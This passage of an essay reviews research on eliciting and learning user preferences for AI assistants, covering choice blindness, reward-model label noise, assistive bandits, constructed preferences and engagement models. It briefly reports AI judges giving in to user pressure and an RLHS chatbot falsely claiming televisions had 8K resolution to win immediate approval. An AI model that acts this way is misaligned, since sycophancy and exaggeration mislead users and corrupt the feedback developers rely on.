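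Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of the pairs. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 completed swaps (13%) on the spot, and at most 26% counting swaps they reported only afterwards. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were merely afraid to speak up.

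Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile when they were now holding a picture of a solemn woman. The original choice had evidently left some trace in this second group, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

Wu applied the method to the kind of feedback that trains AI assistants. He recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After four of the 20 choices, he showed participants the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify it. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as "specific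 and accurate". Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none.

Wu takes this as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states. But the 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary annotation systems don't swap responses. If an annotator clicks A, the system records A, even if she would defend B a few seconds later. An unnoticed swap suggests that she only weakly preferred A, though she may also just have paid little attention. The page showed a single response and labeled it as her choice, so she had little reason to read it again.

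The reasons participants wrote also suggest that many of them hadn't lost track of their choice. After 69 of the 200 swaps, the reason fitted only the response they had originally picked. After 42 it fitted only the substitute, and after 71 it was too vague to match to either. Of the reasons that fitted only one response, 62% fitted the original choice. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. Wu acknowledges that some participants may have noticed the swap without objecting, but considers this immaterial because their silence would still corrupt the training data. Their silence would do so only if the system had actually switched the label.

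A researcher could test whether labels are stable by showing annotators the same pairs again a week later, with the positions reversed. If they made the same choice 95% of the time, the labels would record something stable, even if those annotators could easily be talked into defending the other response. If they made the same choice only 60% of the time, many labels would be close to random. Wu leaves this test to future work. He does report that his participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. That could happen if people share preferences but each report them correctly only 67% of the time, or if they have perfectly stable tastes that differ on 44% of pairs.

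Choice blindness is a more direct concern when a system shows users a record of their own preferences. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that a user likes formal language, displays this as a saved memory and asks whether it is correct. If users behave like Wu's annotators, some will confirm the memory and even explain why it is true, so their confirmation would be poor evidence that it is correct.

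### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. He reversed randomly chosen labels in 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the altered data, and measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in a separate set of pairs. By his estimate, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as annotators had, fell little at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

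The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the gap shrinks so much faster than accuracy. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the score gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Reversing about 23% of the labels at random leaves A with about 63% of the recorded votes and halves the gap to 0.55, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, the response that most annotators prefer keeps the higher score in every pair as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

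Halving every gap would affect the trained assistant in the same way as doubling β, the penalty for straying from the starting model, and a developer could undo it by halving β. The gaps in Wu's models didn't shrink so evenly. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its ranking of about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, which is a reason for developers not to rely on accuracy alone.

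Wu then reversed all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly eliminated the signal in both models. He argues that choice blindness is most likely on close calls like these, but his evidence comes from AI judges. An annotator with no firm view would label close calls roughly at random rather than get every one backwards, so this test overstates the harm that weakly held preferences would do.

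Replacing annotators with AI judges creates other problems. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But when he correctly stated a model's choice and then said the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

### What people say and what they choose

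In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) compared people's choices with the reasons they gave for them. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of email requests and chose which request in each pair they would rather have AI draft a reply to. The requests varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine.

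Across the 750 choices, people more often wanted help with emails that took effort to answer (a correlation of 0.60), while urgency had almost no correlation with their choices. When they ranked the four features afterwards, urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06 against 2.18 for effort, where 1 is most important. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but the gap in average rank was small. The survey also asked how much each feature mattered to whether an email was "worth drafting", and someone may think an urgent email is worth drafting without wanting an AI to do it.

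A correlation of zero across the group doesn't show that urgency was unimportant to individuals. Suppose half the participants want help with urgent emails because they are short of time, and the other half want it only with emails that can wait, because they like to check a draft carefully. Every choice then depends on urgency, and everyone who says so is right, but the opposite preferences of the two halves cancel out in the group correlation.

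Lai and colleagues also compare the reasons people gave right after each choice with those they gave at the end. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the immediate explanations and 66% of the final reflections, which Lai and colleagues treat as massive over-reporting. But the final question invited a list of factors, and people named 2.8 on average, compared with one after each choice. As a share of all factors mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 23%.

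To measure how much this matters in practice, Lai and colleagues turned these findings into simple prediction rules. Weights based on the survey predicted 57.7% of choices, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour 61.3%. The last rule beat the first by about 27 choices out of 750, a statistically significant difference. However, the survey rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%, which exaggerates a difference of 0.12 in average rank. The behavioural weights also seem to come from the same choices they were tested on, which would give them an advantage. Nobody in the study received a draft, so even the choices show only which emails people thought they would want help with.

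Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested predictions on new choices and paid participants according to the results. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose similar lotteries for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions.

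| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The advantage of choices over instructions was less than half a decision out of 13. Choices took little effort to collect, though, because two well-selected ones predicted as well as the average set of instructions. The AI-written instructions show that text can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, but they were more than six times as long as the participants' own, which averaged 239 characters. Ellis and Huang conclude that people mainly have trouble putting their preferences into writing.

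Agents did worse for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a sure 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 40. The theory implies that she should also prefer a 25% chance of 30 dollars to a 20% chance of 40, since both chances are a quarter of what they were. Many people switch to the larger prize. Participants could show up to four reversals of this kind. Among those who showed none, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. A person with such preferences has more to explain, because she has to describe how she treats probabilities as well as how much she values money.

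Results also differed widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. So a developer can't reliably find the better method for each user just by asking them.

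Both studies judged participants' words by how well they predicted further choices of the same kind. This measure favours past choices as a predictor, because people repeat their habits and mistakes. If a participant writes "stop me from chasing the big prize" and then chases it again, an agent that follows her instruction loses a point. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when their words and choices differ.

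Their results support learning from choices when the next decision resembles earlier ones and the user has written only brief instructions. Many requests to an assistant don't meet those conditions. If a user writes that she has just developed a peanut allergy, the assistant couldn't have learned this from a record of her earlier meals. Past choices are more useful for things that people forget to mention. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. Her earlier bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers.

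Models differ in how often they follow a person's instructions when these conflict with the person's choices. When a participant's instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, a Claude agent that had both followed the instructions 67% of the time, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Finding out by trying

Psychologists call predictions about one's own feelings affective forecasts. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. This needn't lead to bad choices. Someone who expects to rate one flat 9 out of 10 and another 6, but would actually rate them 6 and 4, still picks the better flat. They choose wrongly if they overestimate the worse flat by so much that they expect to prefer it, perhaps because they think about its balcony but not the traffic outside.

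People can correct such mistakes by trying things. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model someone who is still doing so in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide her plays between trying them out and using the one that looks best. In the assistive version, a person asks for an option, and a robot sees the request and decides which option she actually gets. She then experiences the result, which the robot can't see. The aim is to keep the team's regret low:

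R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(a_t)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the option she got in round t. In the assistance games described earlier, the human knows the reward from the start, but here she has to discover it.

Suppose a user is choosing between two recipe websites. Recipes from the first turn out well 60% of the time and those from the second 40%, but she doesn't know this. She tries each site once and then goes to the one with the better record, breaking ties at random.

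| Result of one try each | Probability | Chance that she then picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better site succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0 |
| Only the worse site succeeds | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 1 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 24% + 24% = 48% | ½ |

She picks the worse site with probability 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. If she always goes by the record, then in the 16% case she never returns to the better site, because its average is zero after one failure and the worse site's average can never fall that low. An assistant that assumes she is a noisily rational chooser will see her pick the same site every time and conclude that she strongly prefers it. If it then always serves her that site, it will confirm her mistake.

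The same policy works very well for a user who already knows her odds. If she asks for the better site 80% of the time and the worse one by mistake 20% of the time, the assistant can serve whichever site she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove a bound which implies that she will then lose, in expectation, at most one successful recipe in total, however long she continues. With the learning user, the expected loss grows by at least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 recipes every round.

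The assistant can help the learning user by getting her to try both sites more often. After 25 tries of each, the chance that she favours the worse one falls from 40% to about 8%. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can make this work in general if the person asks most often for the option with the best record so far. The robot usually serves the option she has requested most, but occasionally serves each of the others. It does this less and less often but never stops, so her estimates keep improving while the loss from the trials becomes negligible.

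They also show that someone who learns badly alone may be easy to help. Suppose the user follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in which she asks for the same recipe site after a success and the other after a failure. On her own, she keeps switching and uses the better site only 60% of the time. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly how the last recipe turned out. It can keep track of these results, which she doesn't do, and choose as well as if it had observed them directly.

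Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, who had four options and 50 rounds. One kind of learner usually chose the option with the best record and occasionally chose at random. A robot trained to help this kind of learner added about two successes, while a robot trained on the assumption that the learner already knew the best option reduced successes by about four. For four of the five kinds of learner, help based on that assumption was worse than no help. The robot trained for the first kind of learner also helped three of the other kinds, so an assistant may do some good with only a rough idea of how a person learns. Whether such an assistant would help real people remains untested.

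Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extend the model to risk-averse people and let the robot observe the rewards. The robot uses its knowledge of this aversion to cancel it out and make what they call more rational choices. This treats caution as a mistake. A user who would rather have 50 dollars for certain than an even chance of 120 may simply dislike risk. If so, a robot that takes the gamble for her overrules her preference.

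In Chan and colleagues' model, the user can't predict what she will like, but once she has tried something, she always knows how much she liked it. She doesn't need to know why. The man who dislikes noisy restaurants without realising it could therefore learn to avoid particular places, but only after trying each one. An assistant that noticed that noise was the reason could steer him away from some noisy restaurants he hasn't tried. It could also get him to try somewhere quiet, as the robot does when it serves an option the person didn't ask for. The robot in the model doesn't need permission to do that, but a man who asked for a table somewhere lively might want to be consulted first.

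## Preferences that are not yet formed

A user who answers "I'm not sure" when an assistant asks what she wants may be in one of several different situations.

A widower knows how his wife's eulogy should sound and can reject a wrong draft after one sentence, but he cannot describe the tone he wants. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) describes Alice, who wants technical vocabulary when she studies a medical question for an exam and plain language when she faces the same question in an emergency. Her preference is definite each time, but it depends on the context. A first-time hiker shopping for boots has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. He has no preference about it yet, though he might form one within a minute if someone told him what it does. A woman has two job offers, one near her parents and one in the field she loves. She may know everything relevant about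 both and still be unable to rank them.

She seems indifferent between the two jobs, but offering her a small bonus would test this. If she were indifferent, an extra 500 dollars a year from either employer would be enough to make her choose that job. If it isn't, she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them, and economists call such preferences incomplete. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that cases like hers are common, because people have no universal scale for comparing everything they value.

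### One person, two rankings

Standard theories of rational choice assume that a person's ranking of options doesn't depend on how someone asks for it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic compares this to weighing two objects, which come out in the same order on a pan balance and on a sliding scale. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 paper, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, reported experiments in which preferences between gambles did depend on how people were asked. People often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the other.

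The two psychologists repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. One pair of bets had the same average result:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

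Players chose the two bets about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 88% put a higher price on the long shot. So did 87% of the players who had chosen the safer bet.

This inconsistency can cost a player money. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, and is willing to trade at those prices. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some participants kept to the pattern even when it made them lose money this way.

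The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed their own study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These markets may have helped people find a ranking they already had, or taught them to adopt one.

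Slovic thinks this happens because each way of asking draws attention to different features. A price is an amount of money, so people who set one think mainly about the amounts they could win. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes or restaurant dinners instead of money. When people choose, they favour the option that is better on whichever feature seems most important, because that choice is easy to justify. Asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

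Assistants collect preferences in more than one way. A user might pick the franker of two drafts when she sees them side by side, but give the gentler one a higher rating when she sees each alone. More data of both kinds would measure the two rankings more precisely, but would not show which one the assistant should follow.

A reversal doesn't prove that a person had no preference, since one of the two methods may measure it badly. In one experiment, nearly two-thirds of the reversals arose because people overpriced the long shot, naming an amount they would rather have received than the bet itself. Slovic points out that this doesn't make choices the true measure of preference, though it might suggest that prices are the worse one. He thinks that people often construct preferences while answering, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes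 or surgical treatments. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute this to people's limited capacity to process information.

Constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people build specific preferences from more basic values. The hiker has no view on lug depth, but he already cares about not slipping. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to an area and have more stable ones once they gain experience. For example, someone who has drunk coffee every day for ten years doesn't need to work out whether he likes milk in it.

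### When a question has no answer yet

An assistant that asks a clarifying question assumes that the user can answer it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but she can't say why, so she asks for a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of unique tone she wants, and she doesn't know. She realises that she wants to reveal something personal with restraint only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

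To train assistants for such conversations, the researchers built simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal can discover that she wants it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. She can't ask for a cat until the assistant has suggested or shown one, or come close enough with related options. So she can't answer "What type of pet?", but she recognises that she wants a cat when one appears in a draft. The assistant earns a point for every wish it helps her discover and loses up to one point for a long reply.

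Simply instructing a model to help users discover what they want had mixed results. A Llama model mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised the Qwen score to 45.2%.

The results with real people were less clear. Kim and colleagues assigned 75 people to write with the trained model, the original model, or the original model with instructions. In these groups, 84%, 80% and 72% respectively rated the interaction 8 out of 10 or higher. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the original.

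Some participants said that the trained model "knew my needs". They might say this because the model uncovered a wish they already had, or because they adopted its suggestion as their own, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend options they never picked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of latent wishes, and that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

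Their model also assumes that users never abandon a wish once they discover it. The researchers checked this in the 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. But they did not ask the writers to judge the same drafts by a second method, which is how Slovic and Lichtenstein found their reversals.

### How CoPref models a shopper

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, focus on knowledge that the user lacks. Their model, CoPref, describes a shopper who starts out aware of only a few of the features that matter to her. The model assumes that she has a target item x*, and that her preferred value for each feature is the value that x* has. If the target costs less than 50 dollars, for example, she wants something under 50 dollars. Her preference state S_t is the set of features about which she has formed a preference by turn t. After each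 message from the assistant, the set can grow:

S_(t+1) = S_t ∪ {features that the message brings up in a suitable way}

Suitability depends on the type of feature, which CoPref classifies using categories from the economics of information. Shoppers can say what they want from a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge an experience feature, such as the shape of a collar. A credence feature requires technical knowledge, as when someone chooses between viscose and lyocell fabrics.

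| What the assistant does | Search feature | Experience feature | Credence feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | unlocks it | no effect | no effect |
| Shows an example | unlocks it | unlocks it | no effect |
| Gives an explanation | unlocks it | no effect | unlocks it |

Once unlocked, a feature stays in the set. At the end, the shopper judges the assistant's recommendations using only the features in her set. A hiker who has formed no preference about boot width may therefore pass over the right pair even when the assistant recommends it, because he can't tell it from a similar pair.

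To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and different people needed help with different ones. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

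These figures show that people could answer after getting help, but not that the help created a preference. Someone who asked to see necklines may have had a favourite for years without knowing what it was called. Others may have written something only because the form asked again, and any text other than "I don't care" counted as a preference. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking some participants a second time without help, and by asking everyone again a week later with different examples.

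### Testing assistants on CoShop

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which assistants serve simulated shoppers based on CoPref. It has 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books. A language model plays each shopper, who is based on a real person's purchases or ratings. The target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one of the five, using only the features in her set, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

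Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of product, when every preference was specified in advance. Its success rate fell to 27.6% with CoPref shoppers, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56% with these shoppers on any kind of product.

Part of this drop came from having to learn preferences through conversation. In an intermediate test, the assistant had to ask shoppers about their preferences, but they could answer any question about any feature. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time in this test. When the only change was that shoppers needed examples or explanations for some features, its success rate fell by about half, to 27.7%.

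The models relied heavily on questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine, and used a fifth of its questions only to confirm what shoppers had already said. No model volunteered technical explanations, so none unlocked any credence features. Models showed examples but often left out features the shopper hadn't yet considered. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of these examples with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

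The exact scores also depend on how CoShop sorts features into types. If a feature is much more common in a shopper's past purchases than in the catalogue, CoShop treats it as a search feature for her. It treats features that are rare in the catalogue, or that she seems to avoid, as credence features. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book readers. Few people need a technical explanation to know that they want another novel by a writer they love, so real shoppers may be easier to help than these simulated ones.

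### A fixed target

Saracay and colleagues describe CoPref as a model of how people construct preferences. But in its mathematics, the target item determines the shopper's preferred value for every feature before the conversation begins, and only her awareness of those preferences grows. CoPref therefore doesn't assume that users can report what they want, but it still assumes that they already have definite preferences. The tree of wishes in *DiscoverLLM* is also fixed in advance.

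A true explanation can shape a preference as well as uncover one. Suppose a hiker is choosing between a light pair of boots with a shallow tread for 120 dollars and a heavier pair with deep lugs for 160 dollars. If he considers only price and weight, he picks the first pair. If the assistant explains that deep lugs grip better in mud, he picks the second. If it instead explains that heavy boots are tiring on long walks, he feels surer of the first. Both explanations are true, and he may be happy with either pair.

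In CoPref, one of these purchases would be correct because one pair is his target. But if he had no view on tread before the conversation, there may have been no right answer, and the assistant helped decide the outcome by choosing what to explain. A retailer that earns more on the second pair would have a reason to make its assistant bring up mud. Researchers have built formal models of this kind of influence.

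The assistant would influence the hiker even by saying nothing, because he would then decide on price and weight alone. Slovic and two colleagues faced the same difficulty with surveys that ask people what a wetland or cleaner air is worth to them. They recommended that survey designers work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Similarly, the assistant could start with what the hiker already cares about, such as staying upright and not getting tired, and then explain how each feature affects those goals, including the drawbacks.

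### Can better models solve this?

Gârbacea considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from. She replies that people's communication style, expertise and interests are relatively stable, while their urgency, tolerance for risk and desire for detail properly vary with the situation. In her view, an assistant should learn the stable preferences over a long period and adapt to the others as circumstances change, which requires more sophisticated models of the user.

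This is a good answer in Alice's case, because once the assistant knows whether she is facing an exam or an emergency, it can predict how much jargon she wants. But such predictions have been difficult for models. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 simulated conversation histories. A model reads eight earlier conversations and infers what the user will want in a new one. In one history, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen, but computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park. In a third of the histories, the user has the opposite preference in another context, and in another third, the user's preference in the same context has changed.

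None of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, exceeded 50% precision (the share of inferred preferences that were correct) or 65% recall (the share of actual preferences that the model found). The task was also simpler than real life, since each preference depended on a single factor and had come up in an earlier conversation.

*PrefDisco* tested 21 models on users with no history. The models had up to five turns to ask about a user's preferences, but asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, their personalised answers suited the user worse than generic ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models asked too little, whereas in CoShop the models asked many questions and still failed. Much of the difference comes from the simulated users. Those in *PrefDisco* can answer when a model asks about a relevant preference, but the average clothes shopper in CoShop has preferences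 about 37 features, and direct questions can reveal only six of them.

Gârbacea's reply is less convincing when the user has no preference to learn. A model could learn to predict that a casino player will choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Both predictions could be correct and still not show which bet an assistant should buy for her.

Adding uncertainty to the model doesn't solve this. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman prefers the job near her parents. It is assuming she has a ranking that it doesn't know, so asking her seems worthwhile. If she has no ranking, she may name one of the jobs just to end the conversation, and the assistant will become confident about a preference she doesn't have. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested that in such cases there may be nothing to maximise, because people have many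 goals that they can't measure against each other.

### Asking, showing, explaining and acting

Asking works when the user knows the answer. A user can state her budget or allergies, and Alice can say whether she is studying or in an emergency. But questions take time and attention, and *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire* reports that shopping systems that ask people about product features can leave them less satisfied with their choice. If a user says she doesn't know, rephrasing the question is unlikely to help.

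An assistant can help the widower by showing him drafts, because he can recognise the right tone even if he can't name it. Two short openings that differ only in tone would give him something to react to, and he can learn from them even if he rejects both. More options aren't always better, and some participants in the *DiscoverLLM* study found the model's suggestions overwhelming.

The assistant should explain to the hiker, preferably before he buys the boots, what deep lugs do and when they are a disadvantage. He should be free to decide that he doesn't care. The assistant needn't explain every feature in the catalogue, only those that could change his decision and affect something he values.

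Sometimes the assistant should guess instead of asking another question. A user may prefer this when she has asked for something and a poor guess would do little harm and be easy to undo. The woman who had no preference between two titles for her father's slideshow would have been well served by an assistant that picked one and didn't record it as her preference.

A job is too important to pick this way. The assistant can tell the woman with the two offers what each job would be like and help her consider what she would give up. If she still can't rank them and takes the job near her parents, the assistant can record where she works, but it shouldn't infer that she puts family before her career.

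## When one person wants conflicting things

A woman has decided to be asleep by eleven. At eleven she asks an assistant for one more chess puzzle, and at half past twelve she is still solving puzzles. If the assistant learns from her behaviour, it will learn that she wanted the puzzles but not that she also wanted to sleep.

Her conflict is between an impulse and a plan. Present and later judgements can also conflict, as when a man gives a reply five stars on Tuesday and by Thursday regrets following it. People also have preferences about which preferences they have or act on, called higher-order preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) gives the more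 common example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't.

Conflicting preferences differ from ignorance, which ends when someone supplies the missing fact. A man who takes a third helping knowing that it will make him ill is in conflict with himself, but one who orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts is only missing information. A change in tastes isn't a conflict either. If a woman loved nightclubs at twenty and avoids them at forty, an assistant can follow her current preference. The chess player, however, has both of her preferences tonight and will probably have both again tomorrow.

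### The two-selves model

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host wondering whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping someone will take them away.

Kleinberg and colleagues study the same question for online platforms by modelling each user as two decision-makers: an impulsive System 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a System 2, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the platform at all. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misunderstanding them.

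Four numbers describe a user watching a stream of videos:

- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop.
- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- v̄ is the average value of a video to system 2 while it still wants more. After that, videos are worth nothing to it.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one video takes.

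She wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one leaves her better off by v̄ − W. After that she has had enough, but she stays for as long as system 1 keeps responding. This lasts for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of them costs her W. So, on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform and both numbers are zero.

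Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She wants five videos and gains one point from each. The platform tries several feeds that differ only in p.

| p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

If the platform takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it will settle on ten videos, at which point she gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever p is the only thing that varies. Every increase in p up to that point lengthens her sessions, but any further increase makes her quit altogether.

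The platform could also have lengthened her sessions from five videos to nine by showing her videos that interest her for longer. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, her average session is nine videos, as in the table, but she wants all nine and gains nine points from them instead of one.

Moreish content isn't always bad, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose v̄ is 2 + 0.8p instead of a constant 2. Her benefit then rises to 6 at p = 0.5 and falls after that. Session length keeps growing until it reaches about 13.6 videos, where her benefit is again zero.

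Engagement can also mislead when there is no inner conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. One of their examples is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Our user ends up 2 points better off after ten videos worth 1.2 points each, but 5 points better off after five videos worth 2 points each. An assistant could increase its engagement in the same way by spreading one answer over six messages.

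### Finding out which case it is

The platform could ask a user how many videos she had meant to watch. If she says five and she watched nine, the feed is probably too hard to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the gap between the two numbers, because a user who stays away has no gap.

It could also ask users how satisfied they were with a session. In the example, average satisfaction would fall from 5 to 4 to 1 as the feed became more moreish. Comparing long and short sessions within one version of the feed would be less informative. In the model at p = 0.5, her longer sessions are on average her better ones, since those tend to be the ones in which she stayed interested, but she would still be better off with p = 0.

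Breaks help users in some feeds but not in others. Suppose the platform replaces one video in ten with a reminder to take a break, which has no value in itself, doesn't appeal to system 1 and leaves her interest in the videos unchanged. With p = 0.8, her average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1 and her benefit rises from 1 to 1.9. With p = 0, her benefit falls from 5 to 4.4. If many users leave straight after a break, the content is therefore probably moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for two other signs: sessions getting longer while fewer people open the platform, and more users choosing to add break reminders themselves.

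These methods can help a platform estimate p, but they can't show that system 2's preferences should take priority, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume this from the start. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

### Asking again later

Developers can also ask people to judge an assistant's advice once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advised customers played by a language model. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The language model also compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. It judged them as soon as they ended for one chatbot, but for the other it first saw a simulated outcome of the customer's decision, such as whether the television she bought had the 8K resolution she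 needed.

As the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but the actual value of their decisions fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues explain that immediate feedback depends on what the customer expects from her purchase, and a chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. Exaggeration doesn't change what the television can do, so it doesn't improve the feedback she gives once she knows the outcome.

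Two hundred people then took on shopping tasks with one chatbot or the other.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
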